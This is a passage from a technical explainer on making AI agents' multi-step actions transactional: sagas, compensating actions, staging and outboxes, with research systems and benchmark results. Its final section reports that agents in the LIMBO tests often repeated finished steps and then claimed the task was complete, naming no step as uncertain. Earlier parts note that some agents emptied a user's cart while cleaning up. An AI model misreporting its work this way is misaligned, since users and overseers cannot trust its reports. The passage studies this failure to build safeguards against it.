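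Outside companies also have good reason not to offer two-phase commit. A hotel that voted yes would have to keep the room locked until a stranger's coordinator sent its decision, even if that coordinator was down for a week.

Gray identified this limit in 1981, using a human travel agent as his example. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but the airline, car rental company and hotel each complete their own, and the travel agent can't abort any of them afterwards. If the customer cancels, the travel agent has to reverse each booking with a new transaction. Database researchers later developed this approach into the saga.

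## How do compensating actions undo steps that have already taken effect?

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for operations that run too long to hold locks. A saga splits the operation into steps that each commit immediately, and it pairs each step with a compensating action, a new action that offsets the step later. A cancellation offsets a hotel booking, and a refund offsets a charge. Because no service has to prepare and wait, a saga can include airlines, banks and other outside companies.

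### The two permitted histories

Call the steps T1 to Tn and the compensations C1 to Cn−1. The last step needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once it commits. Garcia-Molina and Salem permit two histories:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j smaller than n

In the second history, step j + 1 fails without taking effect, so the saga compensates the j steps before it, starting with the most recent.

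In the transfer of 100 from account A to account B, T1 withdraws the money from A, C1 pays it back and T2 deposits it in B. If B's bank rejects the deposit, the history is T1, C1, and A's balance returns from 200 to 300. C1 adds 100 to the current balance instead of restoring the old one, because the balance may have changed since the withdrawal. If a salary of 500 has arrived in the meantime, adding 100 gives 800, but writing back 300 would erase the salary.

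Undoing steps this way is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system instead resumes from a saved point and repeats the failed step until it succeeds. A saga that can always go forward needs no compensating actions, but few can. For example, if the bank has closed account B, the deposit will fail however many times the system retries it.

Forward recovery can also use a different call from the one that failed. In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed transactions that can continue after a step fails, because another database can often do the same job. Similarly, a travel agent books another hotel when the first is full. Their model also allows steps with no compensating action in the same transaction, which raises the question of where to put them.

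### The point of no return

Database researchers later addressed this by sorting steps into three kinds. Some steps have a compensation. Others, such as emailing an itinerary, have none but will succeed if the system retries them enough times. A step with neither property is called a pivot, and it is the saga's point of no return. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a pivot because the airline won't take the ticket back and may have no seats left.

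The safe order follows from what the saga can do after each failure:

1. If a step before the pivot fails, the saga has to go back, so every step before the pivot needs a compensation.
2. If the pivot fails, it leaves nothing behind, and the saga goes back in the same way.
3. If a step after the pivot fails, the saga can't go back, so every step after the pivot must be one that eventually succeeds.

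A saga can have only one pivot. If it had two, the second might fail after the first had succeeded, leaving the saga unable to undo the first or finish. A step that has a compensation and is sure to succeed can come before or after the pivot.

A lock-in for a saga therefore has to change its rule at the pivot, the step after which the operation can no longer be reversed. Until then, the harness may let the operation end once it is either completed or reversed. Afterward, the harness has to keep the operation open until the remaining steps are done or a named person takes over.

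### A trip that exceeds its budget

Suppose a user gives an agent 1,500 euros for a trip. The flight costs 900 euros and is non-refundable, and the hotel costs 700 euros with free cancellation. To save time, the agent makes both bookings in parallel. It checks each price separately against the full 1,500 euros and pays for both. The total is 1,600 euros, 100 over budget, so the agent aborts. The hotel refunds the 700 euros, but the user loses the 900 euros spent on the flight.

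Whatever remains after all the compensations have run is the residue. Here it is a 900-euro loss and a ticket for a trip without a hotel, even though nothing went wrong during the abort. Other orders give different results:

| Order | What happens | Money lost after the abort |
|---|---|---|
| Both in parallel | Both bookings succeed, and the total is 1,600 euros | 900 euros |
| Flight, then hotel | The flight leaves 600 euros, too little for the hotel | 900 euros |
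| Hotel, then flight | The hotel leaves 800 euros, too little for the flight, so the agent cancels the hotel | None |
| Both prices added up first | The agent sees a total of 1,600 euros and books nothing | None |

Booking the hotel first follows the rule because the hotel booking has a compensation and the flight is the pivot. The agent can then look for a cheaper hotel. If it finds one for 550 euros, also with free cancellation, it books that hotel, buys the flight, bringing the total to 1,450 euros, and emails the itinerary last.

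Adding up the prices first is the simplest protection, but the agent still needs to book in the right order. The fare may rise to 1,000 euros while the agent is booking the hotel, and the agent then needs to be able to cancel the hotel. Parallel bookings can also work if the agent pays for neither until it has reserved each one's share of the budget. If it reserves 900 euros for the flight and pays immediately, it discovers that the hotel doesn't fit the budget only after the money is gone.

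If the hotel is non-refundable too, the saga has two pivots and neither booking order is safe. The agent may be able to avoid this by paying more for a refundable room. Suppose the budget covers both bookings, the hotel offers a non-refundable rate of 640 euros and a flexible rate of 700 euros, and q is the chance that the flight sells out after the agent has booked the hotel. The non-refundable rate costs 640 euros whether or not the flight sells out, while the flexible rate costs 700 × (1 − q) euros on average, because the agent can cancel the room if the flight sells out. The flexible rate is the better choice if q is above about 8.6%. The agent has to buy the flight before the hotel's cancellation deadline, when the flexible rate stops being refundable.

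### Rules for running compensations

The right order makes a clean abort possible, but the compensations still have to run. Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a manual page for a system that runs long workflows, gives the example of opening a customer account. The workflow creates the account, adds an address, adds a client record and links a bank account. When the last step fails, the workflow disconnects the bank account, removes the client record and clears the address. It leaves the empty account in place, which is considered acceptable in this example.

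Temporal recommends recording each compensation before its step runs. A card payment, for example, may go through even though the workflow never receives the reply. If the workflow recorded the refund only after receiving confirmation, it would have no refund to run. This recommendation is stricter than the original saga, which assumes that a failed step has no effect. Recording the compensation afterwards is simpler, but it suits only steps that either complete fully or change nothing.

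A compensation recorded early must do no harm if the step never happened, and it must work without details from the missing reply. An agent can't cancel a hotel booking with a confirmation number it never received, so it should send its own identifier with the booking and use a cancellation tool that accepts that identifier.

Compensations have to be safe to repeat, because the workflow may crash just after issuing a refund and issue it again when it restarts. They run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a bank may refuse to delete a client who still has a linked account.

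A compensation can itself fail. Temporal advises retrying it without an overall time limit. If it still can't succeed, the workflow should log the failure, run the other compensations and alert a person. The alert turns a failed abort into a documented handover, which is a permitted way for the operation to end. The Python example on the same page doesn't follow this advice, because its loop stops when a compensation fails with an error that retrying can't fix, and the remaining compensations never run. Developers who copy the example should add error handling for this case.

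### What remains after an undo

The steps of a saga take effect one at a time, so other people and programs can act on the intermediate states. A saga has no locks to prevent this. If another program refuses a payment while account A is 100 short, restoring the 100 does not undo the refusal or any late fee it causes. Temporal advises against sagas for operations that must look atomic to outsiders.

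Compensating actions also don't undo what people did in response to the original step. A colleague who sees the trip in a shared calendar might buy a ticket to join it. Cancelling the trip removes the calendar entry but not the colleague's ticket, and the agent usually can't tell who acted on the entry.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make this one of three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent undoing the change must already have the authority to write that state back. And nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. They rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents:

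| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 |
| R1 | The earlier state can return exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

Only 49 of the 203 tools that change anything, about 24%, are in R1 or R2, the classes a saga can rely on for its compensations. But the researchers drafted these ratings with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a selection of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient, so the draft may overstate how much agents can undo.

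Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo methods. In one experiment, the test software used a saved copy to try to reverse an agent's edit to a file. Restoring the whole copy worked for all four test files when nobody had edited them since, but it erased later edits every time. Merging the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if they were in separate paragraphs. If both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

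The same problem arose in a database test. The researchers created a table, added a row on behalf of another user, and then undid the creation by deleting the table. The database matched its initial state, so a check comparing the two states would have passed this undo even though the other user's row was gone. A safer method first tests whether anything has changed since the agent's step, and stops if it has. When the researchers reversed an update only if the row still held the agent's value, later changes to that row survived.

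The Git test involves the lock-in that keeps a merge open. Undoing an ordinary commit with a soft reset restored everything the researchers measured. When the commit had completed a merge, the same command brought back the files but not MERGE_HEAD or the other markers that show a merge is in progress. Whoever opens the project next would find the files of an unfinished merge but no record that the merge is still open.

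These tests show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test specific claims and used only two to four small variants of each. They made the later edits in sequence, so nothing changed while an undo was running. The tests also had no real outside observers, so they provide no evidence about how people react.

### SagaLLM

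Programmers traditionally write a saga's steps and compensations in advance. An agent decides on its steps as it goes, so it needs compensations for a sequence nobody has seen before. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models to supply them. The system is for groups of agents, and the paper illustrates it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget.

A person first approves the itinerary. Models then generate the workflow, with one agent to carry out each booking and another to compensate it. Before the system accepts a result, a separate validation agent checks that the output has the required fields, the hotel covers every night, the total is within budget and the bookings fit together. If a check fails, a coordinator works out which bookings depend on the failed one, runs their compensations in reverse order and replans that part of the trip.

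The design departs from the rules above in two places. First, it records a compensation only after the step has committed, so a crash between the two leaves a booking without a recorded way to cancel it. Second, the example books the outbound flight first and the return flight last. Chang and Geng list cancellation as the compensation for both, and in one version of the paper they add "with applicable fees". If the tickets are non-refundable, both bookings are pivots, one at the start of the saga and one at the end.

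Chang and Geng tested the system on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark they had built, and compared it with four standalone models in March 2025. In one problem, a group has to collect a wedding gift and some clothes before a photo session, and at 1:00 pm an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. This is good evidence for keeping the record of completed steps outside the model, since the model rescheduled a trip the driver had already made.

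Chang and Geng's tests of SagaLLM are weak evidence that compensation works. The tasks involved planning schedules, so no agent had to cancel a real booking or cope with a failed refund. Chang and Geng present individual schedules rather than failure rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled a traffic alert correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible.

### Robust Agent Compensation

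Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move most of the recovery out of the model. RAC sits between an existing agent and its tools. It writes each call to a log as pending before running it, and marks it as completed or failed afterwards. When a call fails, RAC proceeds in a fixed sequence:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a model for an alternative tool and tries that.
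3. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate everything the agent has done, in reverse order of dependence.
4. It adds a report of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

To reverse a flight booking, RAC must identify "cancel flight" as the matching tool and the booking's confirmation number as the input that tool needs. It looks for this information first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's MCP description, for which Perera and colleagues propose a new field. If neither has it, RAC queries a model.

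Perera and colleagues' main claim is that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than model-led recovery, or more, in both time and tokens, though elsewhere in the paper they give the gain as 1.5 to 3 times. The model-led system they tested was SagaLLM, whose code they had to repair themselves after it failed to run and its authors did not reply. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

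The gain depends heavily on the task. On five REALM-Bench problems, SagaLLM used 1.7 to 26 times as many tokens as RAC and took 8 to 43 times as long. But an agent without any recovery system also solved all five in every run, and it used fewer tokens than RAC on three of them. The other benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. On the airline and shop tasks, RAC was faster than SagaLLM but used nearly as many tokens. On the phone tasks, RAC took 58 seconds and used 176,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 32 seconds and used 100,000. But RAC finished 99% of the phone tasks, whereas SagaLLM finished 2% and got credit for safely declining the rest.

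Three added problems are more informative about compensation, because their instructions don't mention the failure in advance. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
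| Machines fail permanently | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The flight problem tests a saga most directly, since the agent must cancel the first two bookings and leave nothing behind. RAC did best with the weaker model, but with GPT-5.4 every system failed every time. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations. Even in its better result, RAC logged 15 compensations for a task that requires two cancellations, which suggests that the agent kept rebooking after each rollback. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that RAC doesn't guarantee a clean reversal.

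Replanning can be even more wasteful. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the problem with permanent failures, it replanned ten times, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up. With a real airline or bank, each compensation would have had an external effect. A harness should limit how often an agent can restart the same saga.

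### Who should choose the compensation?

Letting the model choose how to undo a step has the advantage of working with tools nobody has prepared. Developers can't foresee every sequence an agent might produce, and MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't name the tool that reverses it. The disadvantage is that the model may pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong booking number, and it has to choose just after something has failed. In the AppWorld recordings, some agents emptied a user's cart while trying to clean up after themselves.

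The RAC tests don't settle the matter. A model found the compensations in most of them. Perera and colleagues repeated seven of the problems with action-compensation pairs specified by hand, and RAC succeeded in every run with both methods. They didn't report results with hand-specified pairs for the flight problem, where specifying them might have mattered most.

The stronger argument for fixed code is that an agent needs to know which steps it can cancel before it chooses their order, for example when deciding whether to book the hotel or the flight first. RAC looks for a compensation during the rollback, after the steps have already run. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so an agent that has emailed a client could receive a report of a complete rollback even though the client still has the email. Perera and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that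 many harmless functions, such as printing a line of text, also have no inverse, and raising an error for each of them would disrupt normal work.

Waghmare and Sufi use the opposite default and treat an unknown tool as irreversible, so the agent has to ask a person before using it. This causes more interruptions, but they become less frequent as developers label their tools. The cautious default is better for any tool that might write data or contact someone, because an unnecessary question wastes a minute of the user's time, while wrongly assuming that nothing happened can leave the operation in a partial state that nobody knows about.

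The person who builds a tool is best placed to specify its compensating action, the details that action needs and the deadline for using it. Fixed code can then record each compensation before its step runs, run the compensations in the right order and check for later changes. The model can still make the choices that depend on what the user wants, such as whether a cheaper hotel or a later flight would do. Some tools, such as those that send email, have no compensation, so the message should go out only when nothing else in the operation can force an abort.

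## Can an agent's actions be held back until the whole operation is ready?

A harness can often hold back an agent's actions by recording them instead of carrying them out at once, which is called staging. When the agent asks to send an email, for example, the harness stores the email and sends it only after every other part of the operation is ready. If the operation aborts, the harness deletes the stored email, and no compensating action is needed.

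In 1981, Gray identified which actions need to be held back. When a transaction aborts, the system can ignore some actions, such as writes to a temporary file, and must undo others, such as ordinary database changes. Gray called the rest "real" actions because they cannot be undone, and his examples involve cash dispensers and airplane wings. His scheme defers a real action until the transaction commits, so a cash machine would pay out only once the withdrawal is final.

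### Shadow copies and outboxes

For changes on the agent's own machine, the harness can use a shadow copy. It directs the agent's edits and later reads to the copy, so the agent sees its own edits while everyone else still sees the original. The harness then applies the changes to the original at commit or discards the copy at abort. A shadow copy would have kept Gupta's original files in place until the commit. The data agent in *Agentic Transaction* works similarly, adding an attempt's changes to its workspace only after they pass validation.

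Outgoing messages and calls to other services go into an outbox, a stored list of things to send. The agent receives a reply that the message is queued, and it can continue with the next step.

Ordinary business software has used outboxes for years. In an example from arc42's *transactional outbox*, a shop marks order 4711 as paid and writes a message about the payment to its outbox in one database transaction. A separate program, the relay, then sends the message to the invoicing and shipping software. If the shop's software crashes just after the commit, the message stays in the outbox and the relay sends it after the restart.

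Richardson's *Pattern* points out that the relay may crash after sending a message but before recording that it did so, and then send the message again, so the receiver has to recognise duplicates. The message also arrives a little later than the database change, which is why morling.dev's *revisiting the outbox pattern* describes the result as eventual consistency rather than a full transaction.

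If the agent stops running before the commit, none of the staged actions have taken effect, so there is nothing to undo. A saga, by contrast, needs a working process to run its compensations. Unlike two-phase commit, staging doesn't need special support from the receiving service, so it works with any email server.

The harness releases the staged effects together at the end, which also leaves less time for a crash between the first and the last. The agent making the transfer got the same benefit by leaving both payments until after its lookups.

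### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine staging with compensation. Atomix is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resources a call may touch and assigns its effect to a class:

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | At commit | At abort |
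|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel reservation that can be cancelled | The tool runs, and the agent gets the real reply | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Atomix stores the change and replies that it is staged | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible and gated | An email | Atomix holds the call and replies that it is queued | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards the call |

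Reversible effects are not staged at all. They take effect immediately, and people outside can see them before the commit.

A transaction starts open, so the agent can add to it. Once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the part of the harness that coordinates the agents) seals it. A sealed transaction accepts no further reads or effects, and if one arrives anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction. Sealing is necessary because Atomix can't check whether a transaction is ready to commit while its contents are still changing.

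The commit rule exists because several agents may be working on the same resources. Atomix gives every piece of work a number, called an epoch, and later work gets higher numbers. Each resource has a frontier, a marker showing how far earlier work on it has been settled. The orchestrator may move a resource's frontier up to epoch e only when every transaction that touches the resource and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted.

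Let R(T) be the set of resources that transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

All earlier work on anything T depends on must have ended. Atomix then checks whether another transaction has changed something since T read it, and aborts T if so. Finally, it runs any check the developer has supplied, such as a limit on the total price.

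### One booking, from start to finish

Mohammadi and colleagues use a holiday booking as their example. With epochs added for illustration, it runs like this:

1. The agent reserves a hotel at epoch 11, a flight at 12 and a car at 13. All three can be cancelled, so Atomix makes the reservations immediately and passes on the confirmations.
2. The agent asks for a confirmation email at epoch 14. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
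3. The orchestrator seals the transaction, whose highest epoch is 14.
4. A second agent working for the same user began looking for a hotel for the same nights at epoch 9 and hasn't finished. The frontier for those nights can't pass 9, so the booking waits.
5. The second agent gives up without booking anything. The frontier moves to 14, the booking commits, and Atomix sends the email.

If the second agent had booked a room instead, the first agent's view of those nights would have been out of date, so Atomix would have cancelled the three reservations, discarded the email and tried again with the new information. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels whatever it has already reserved, in reverse order. If a cancellation fails or leaves a fee, Atomix marks the result as unresolved and reports it to an operator.

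If the whole system crashes before the commit, the email never goes out, but the reservations stand until something cancels them. Atomix therefore still needs a stored record of the reversible steps and a process to act on it.

Gating could have saved the cost of the non-refundable flight on the over-budget trip. If the ticket's adapter had classed the purchase as irreversible, Atomix would have held it, and a check on the total could then have stopped the operation. The developer has to write that check. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without such a check and none with it.

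The same is true of an agent that wrongly decides it has finished. If it reserves the hotel, forgets the flight and ends its turn, Atomix can seal and commit a transaction that contains only the hotel reservation. Staging makes the recorded actions take effect together, but it can't detect a missing one.

### What the Atomix tests show

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the shop tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark used to test RAC. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The test software made each tool call fail with a fixed probability, for example by blocking the call, losing the reply after the call took effect, or delivering the call twice. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task with no duplicates or leftover effects.

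| Method | No faults, 10 tasks | 10% of calls fail, 30 tasks | 30% of calls fail, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At a 30% fault rate, six of the seven alternatives to Atomix succeeded on between 0% and 7% of tasks. The seventh, checkpoint replay, restores the workflow's saved state after a failure and runs it again from there. It succeeded on 16 of the 30 tasks and Atomix on 17, a statistical tie. The two also tied in a larger comparison at a 10% fault rate, where Atomix had 67 clean runs out of 114 and checkpoint replay had 61.

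Oddly, Atomix did better with some faults than with none, which suggests that the samples are small. The 30% fault rate was also a stress setting, not an estimate of how often real tools fail. When faults came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded on 67% of the tasks, compared with 60% for an agent without transactions. Real outages often come in bursts, so the practical advantage may be closer to these 7 percentage points than to the gap in the table.

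The email test is more relevant to staging. An agent requested an email as part of an operation that then had to abort, for one of five reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout. Of the 500 emails that should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200, and Saga compensation sent 400 because it can't recall an email. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out.

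Two other methods that hold the email back also leaked none, so the protection comes from holding the call, which doesn't require Atomix's frontiers. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to set up, with about 17 lines of code per tool against 30 to 50 for the other two. When they combined faults, competing agents and irreversible messages at a 30% fault rate, 65% of runs were clean with Atomix, compared with 62% or 63% with three other methods and 25% with checkpoint replay.

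The researchers built simplified versions of all the alternatives inside their own test software, so the results aren't a ranking of the commercial products that use similar methods. Their prototype runs as a single process and doesn't guarantee that each effect happens exactly once after a crash. They killed it at four points, 50 times each, and it never duplicated an effect. But when they killed it after it had logged an effect but before it carried the effect out, the effect was lost all 50 times. If the operation had already been approved, a lost email would leave it half finished. The outbox in the order 4711 example would have sent the message after the restart.

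### How Cordon stages a whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back more. Cordon puts every outgoing action it handles into an outbox, even one that a later call could reverse, and it makes local changes in a shadow copy. It treats the agent's whole task as one transaction with three phases:

1. In the prepare phase, the agent works. Cordon collects its changes and outgoing actions, and records which results each of them was based on.
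2. In the validate phase, Cordon checks the collected actions against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
3. If the check passes, Cordon commits by applying the local changes and releasing the approved actions. Otherwise it aborts and discards both.

Before committing, Cordon saves a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, it uses this list and its other records to decide what to do:

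| State before the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that a command ran | Aborts |
| A command had partly run | Asks a person to review it |
| Validating | Returns to validation |
| Ready to commit | Completes the local changes if the staged files still match the list, and otherwise rolls back |
| An outgoing action already sent | Doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

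Cordon's main result is mostly about unsafe data flow. Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows. In their leading example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they would leak the key. Other workflows changed sensitive files or deleted too many at once. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Nine existing kinds of defence, adapted for the comparison and each tested on five of the workflows, stopped 14 in total. This supports checking a whole task before releasing its effects, but the danger in these workflows was that the agent would finish the task rather than stop halfway.

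The rollback test does concern half-finished work. In each of its five scripted sequences, an agent takes a bad step, the system rolls it back, and a check determines whether work can continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials, discarding the staged changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and leaving nothing behind. Git's restore command passed none and left a median of 73 differences, because it doesn't remove files that Git isn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 of 15, failing where the bad step had changed file permissions.

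These trials used no model and tested local files rather than bookings or payments. The short rollback time also excludes preparing the shadow copy. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and about 100 with Git's restore. Cordon's file snapshots also skip some large or busy folders, including the one where Git records an open merge, so Cordon may be unable to roll back a half-finished Git operation.

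Staging doesn't seem to lower performance on ordinary tasks much. On parts of τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents scored about the same with Cordon as without it.

### When the agent can't wait for the real reply

Some tasks require a real answer before the agent can choose its next step. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating for its user. The agent can't learn how the other side will react until it sends an offer, and it can't learn this from a reply that the offer is queued. It therefore has to send the offer before the rest of the operation is ready, and after that it can only withdraw the offer.

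They suggest two partial solutions for other cases. A price quote lets the agent check the budget without buying anything. A hold that expires lets it reserve a seat and get a real answer. The hold is especially useful for a lock-in because it undoes itself even if the agent and its harness both fail. But if the agent takes too long, it loses the seat before the operation commits.

Holding actions back can cause trouble even when the agent doesn't need a reply, because the world can change while they wait. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to promote a saved copy of some data after seeing it pass validation. Before the commit, someone may update the copy's audit information, which is harmless, or the copy may fail a new validation, which makes promoting it unsafe. Both events change the version number.

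Atomix's check for outdated reads relies on version numbers, so it would abort in either case. Those numbers also track only changes made through Atomix. If an airline raises its fare while a ticket purchase is waiting, the version number stays the same and the purchase can go ahead at the higher price. A check just before release should look up the fare again and test whether the trip is still within budget, rather than whether anything has changed.

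### What happens when a tool has the wrong label

An adapter that classes email as reversible removes the protection without causing any visible error. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class in the email test, Atomix let 300 of the 500 invalid emails through. Atomix also allowed 66 conflicting changes in 200 trials where the list of affected resources was too short. A list that is too long only makes agents wait unnecessarily.

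Developers can't rely on tools to come with the right labels. MCP has no standard label for whether a tool supports staging. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools offered by remote MCP servers in July 2026, and only 12.9% had a usable label for whether their changes are destructive, though read-only tools don't need one. The person setting up the harness has to classify the rest, and the safest default is to hold any call whose effect is unknown.

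The harness also has to handle every call, because an agent that can run its own commands could bypass the outbox and send an email directly. Cordon rejects tools it can't interpret or records that they crossed its boundary, but recording this doesn't undo a sent email.

### Why two irreversible effects can't go out as one

Suppose an agent arranging a move has to pay a non-refundable deposit on a new flat and send notice to end the lease on the old one. The harness stages both actions, checks everything and sends the notice, but the process crashes before it pays the deposit. By the time it restarts, another tenant has taken the new flat. The harness can no longer complete the operation, and it can't reverse it because the old landlord has already accepted the notice.

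Better staging software wouldn't prevent this. The harness has to contact two separate services, so there is always a moment when one has acted and the other hasn't. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no layer above the tools can remove that moment in general. If the harness declares the operation committed, a required effect may be missing, and if it declares the operation aborted, an effect it can't undo remains. Only the services could solve the problem, by taking part in two-phase commit. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Atomix.

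The order of release still matters. The new landlord may refuse the deposit, while the notice will almost certainly get through if the harness keeps sending it. The harness should therefore send the notice only after the deposit payment succeeds, which is the rule for a saga's point of no return. Atomix instead releases effects in the order of their epochs, so if the agent wrote the notice first, it would go out first. A harness should sort the queue before releasing it. If both landlords could still refuse, no order is safe, and a person should approve the operation before either effect goes out.

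When a release keeps failing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not. If a named person receives that record, the operation has ended in a documented handover. But if the harness sends the deposit and crashes before the bank replies, the record may be impossible to complete, because the payment may or may not have gone through.

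## What should happen when a step times out and its outcome is unknown?

Suppose a company's agent has to settle a 400-euro invoice by charging the customer's saved card, marking the invoice as paid and emailing a receipt. The harness sends the charge request, gets no reply for thirty seconds and reports a timeout to the model.

The timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. The request may have got lost on its way to the payment service, so the card was never charged. The service may have charged the card, and its reply got lost on the way back. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue, and the charge will go through in a minute or an hour. The agent can't tell these cases apart, and each obvious reaction is wrong in at least one of them:

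| Reaction | The charge never ran | The charge ran, but the reply got lost | The charge will run later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge again | Correct | The customer pays 800 euros | The customer pays 800 euros |
| Assume success and mark the invoice as paid | The company never gets its money | Correct | Correct once the charge runs |
| Refund the customer and abort | The customer may receive 400 euros for nothing | Correct | The service may reject the refund and then make the charge |
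| Abort without a refund | Correct | The customer has paid, but the invoice is still open | The customer pays later, but the invoice is still open |

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight anomalies that arise when agents use outside tools. All four mistakes are among them, under the names duplicated effect, missing committed effect, orphaned compensation and uncompensated residue. By their definition, a blind refund is a mistake even if the charge turns out to have gone through, because the agent guessed at the outcome. A refund tool can avoid the guess by looking up the charge and paying only if it finds one, though it would also have to handle a charge still in the queue.

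A payment service doesn't take part in two-phase commit, so there is no coordinator to query. The outcome stays unknown unless the service provides a way to check it. Without one, Trofimov and Novikov argue, no software above the tool can both close the operation and rule out all four mistakes. Waiting avoids the mistakes but leaves the invoice unsettled.

### How often agents repeat a finished step

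Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured what agents do in this situation. Li built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. The agents got ordinary office tasks, such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. During each task, LIMBO could cause one of twelve faults:

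| What the agent sees | What really happened | Number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | The step never ran, ran before the reply got lost, ran 90 seconds later, or ran between 40 seconds and two hours later | 4 |
| A server error | The step never ran, or ran anyway | 2 |
| A timeout on a batch of changes | Only the first half ran | 1 |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the step ran twice | 1 |
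| A clear refusal, such as a rate limit or an outage | The step never ran | 4 |

LIMBO kept a ledger of every effect that took place, and a program graded the runs against it. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The results depend on whether checking the current state would have shown whether the step had run. When the step had run but the reply was missing, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%. Duplicates were more common when a step succeeded but returned a server error, at 8% for the six strongest models and 47% for the weaker two. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only part of the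 test.

When the request was still on its way, the strong models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest at 72%. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request, and the agent reported the task as completed.

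Agents that waited before trying again did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using a service whose listings lag behind its real state, and they waited for the documented lag to pass. But they counted from the error message, which came before the request had run. Of the 84 agents that never repeated the step, about 99% got exactly one effect.

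When the network delivered a request twice, the strong models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of episodes. The agent saw an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check. The rate was almost the same for every strong model, which suggests that it depends mainly on how many of LIMBO's tools lack protection against double delivery.

These percentages apply only after a fault has occurred, so they don't show how often real services lose replies or delay requests. Li's instructions also included a sentence requiring every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests. Users rarely state this requirement, so duplicates may be more common with ordinary instructions than in the main results.

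Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they had created. In 90% of the 1,279 main-test episodes with a duplicate, the agent said in its final report that the task was completed, and in 80% it also listed no step as uncertain. In the invoice example, the company would probably learn about the second charge from the customer.

### Why checking first is not enough

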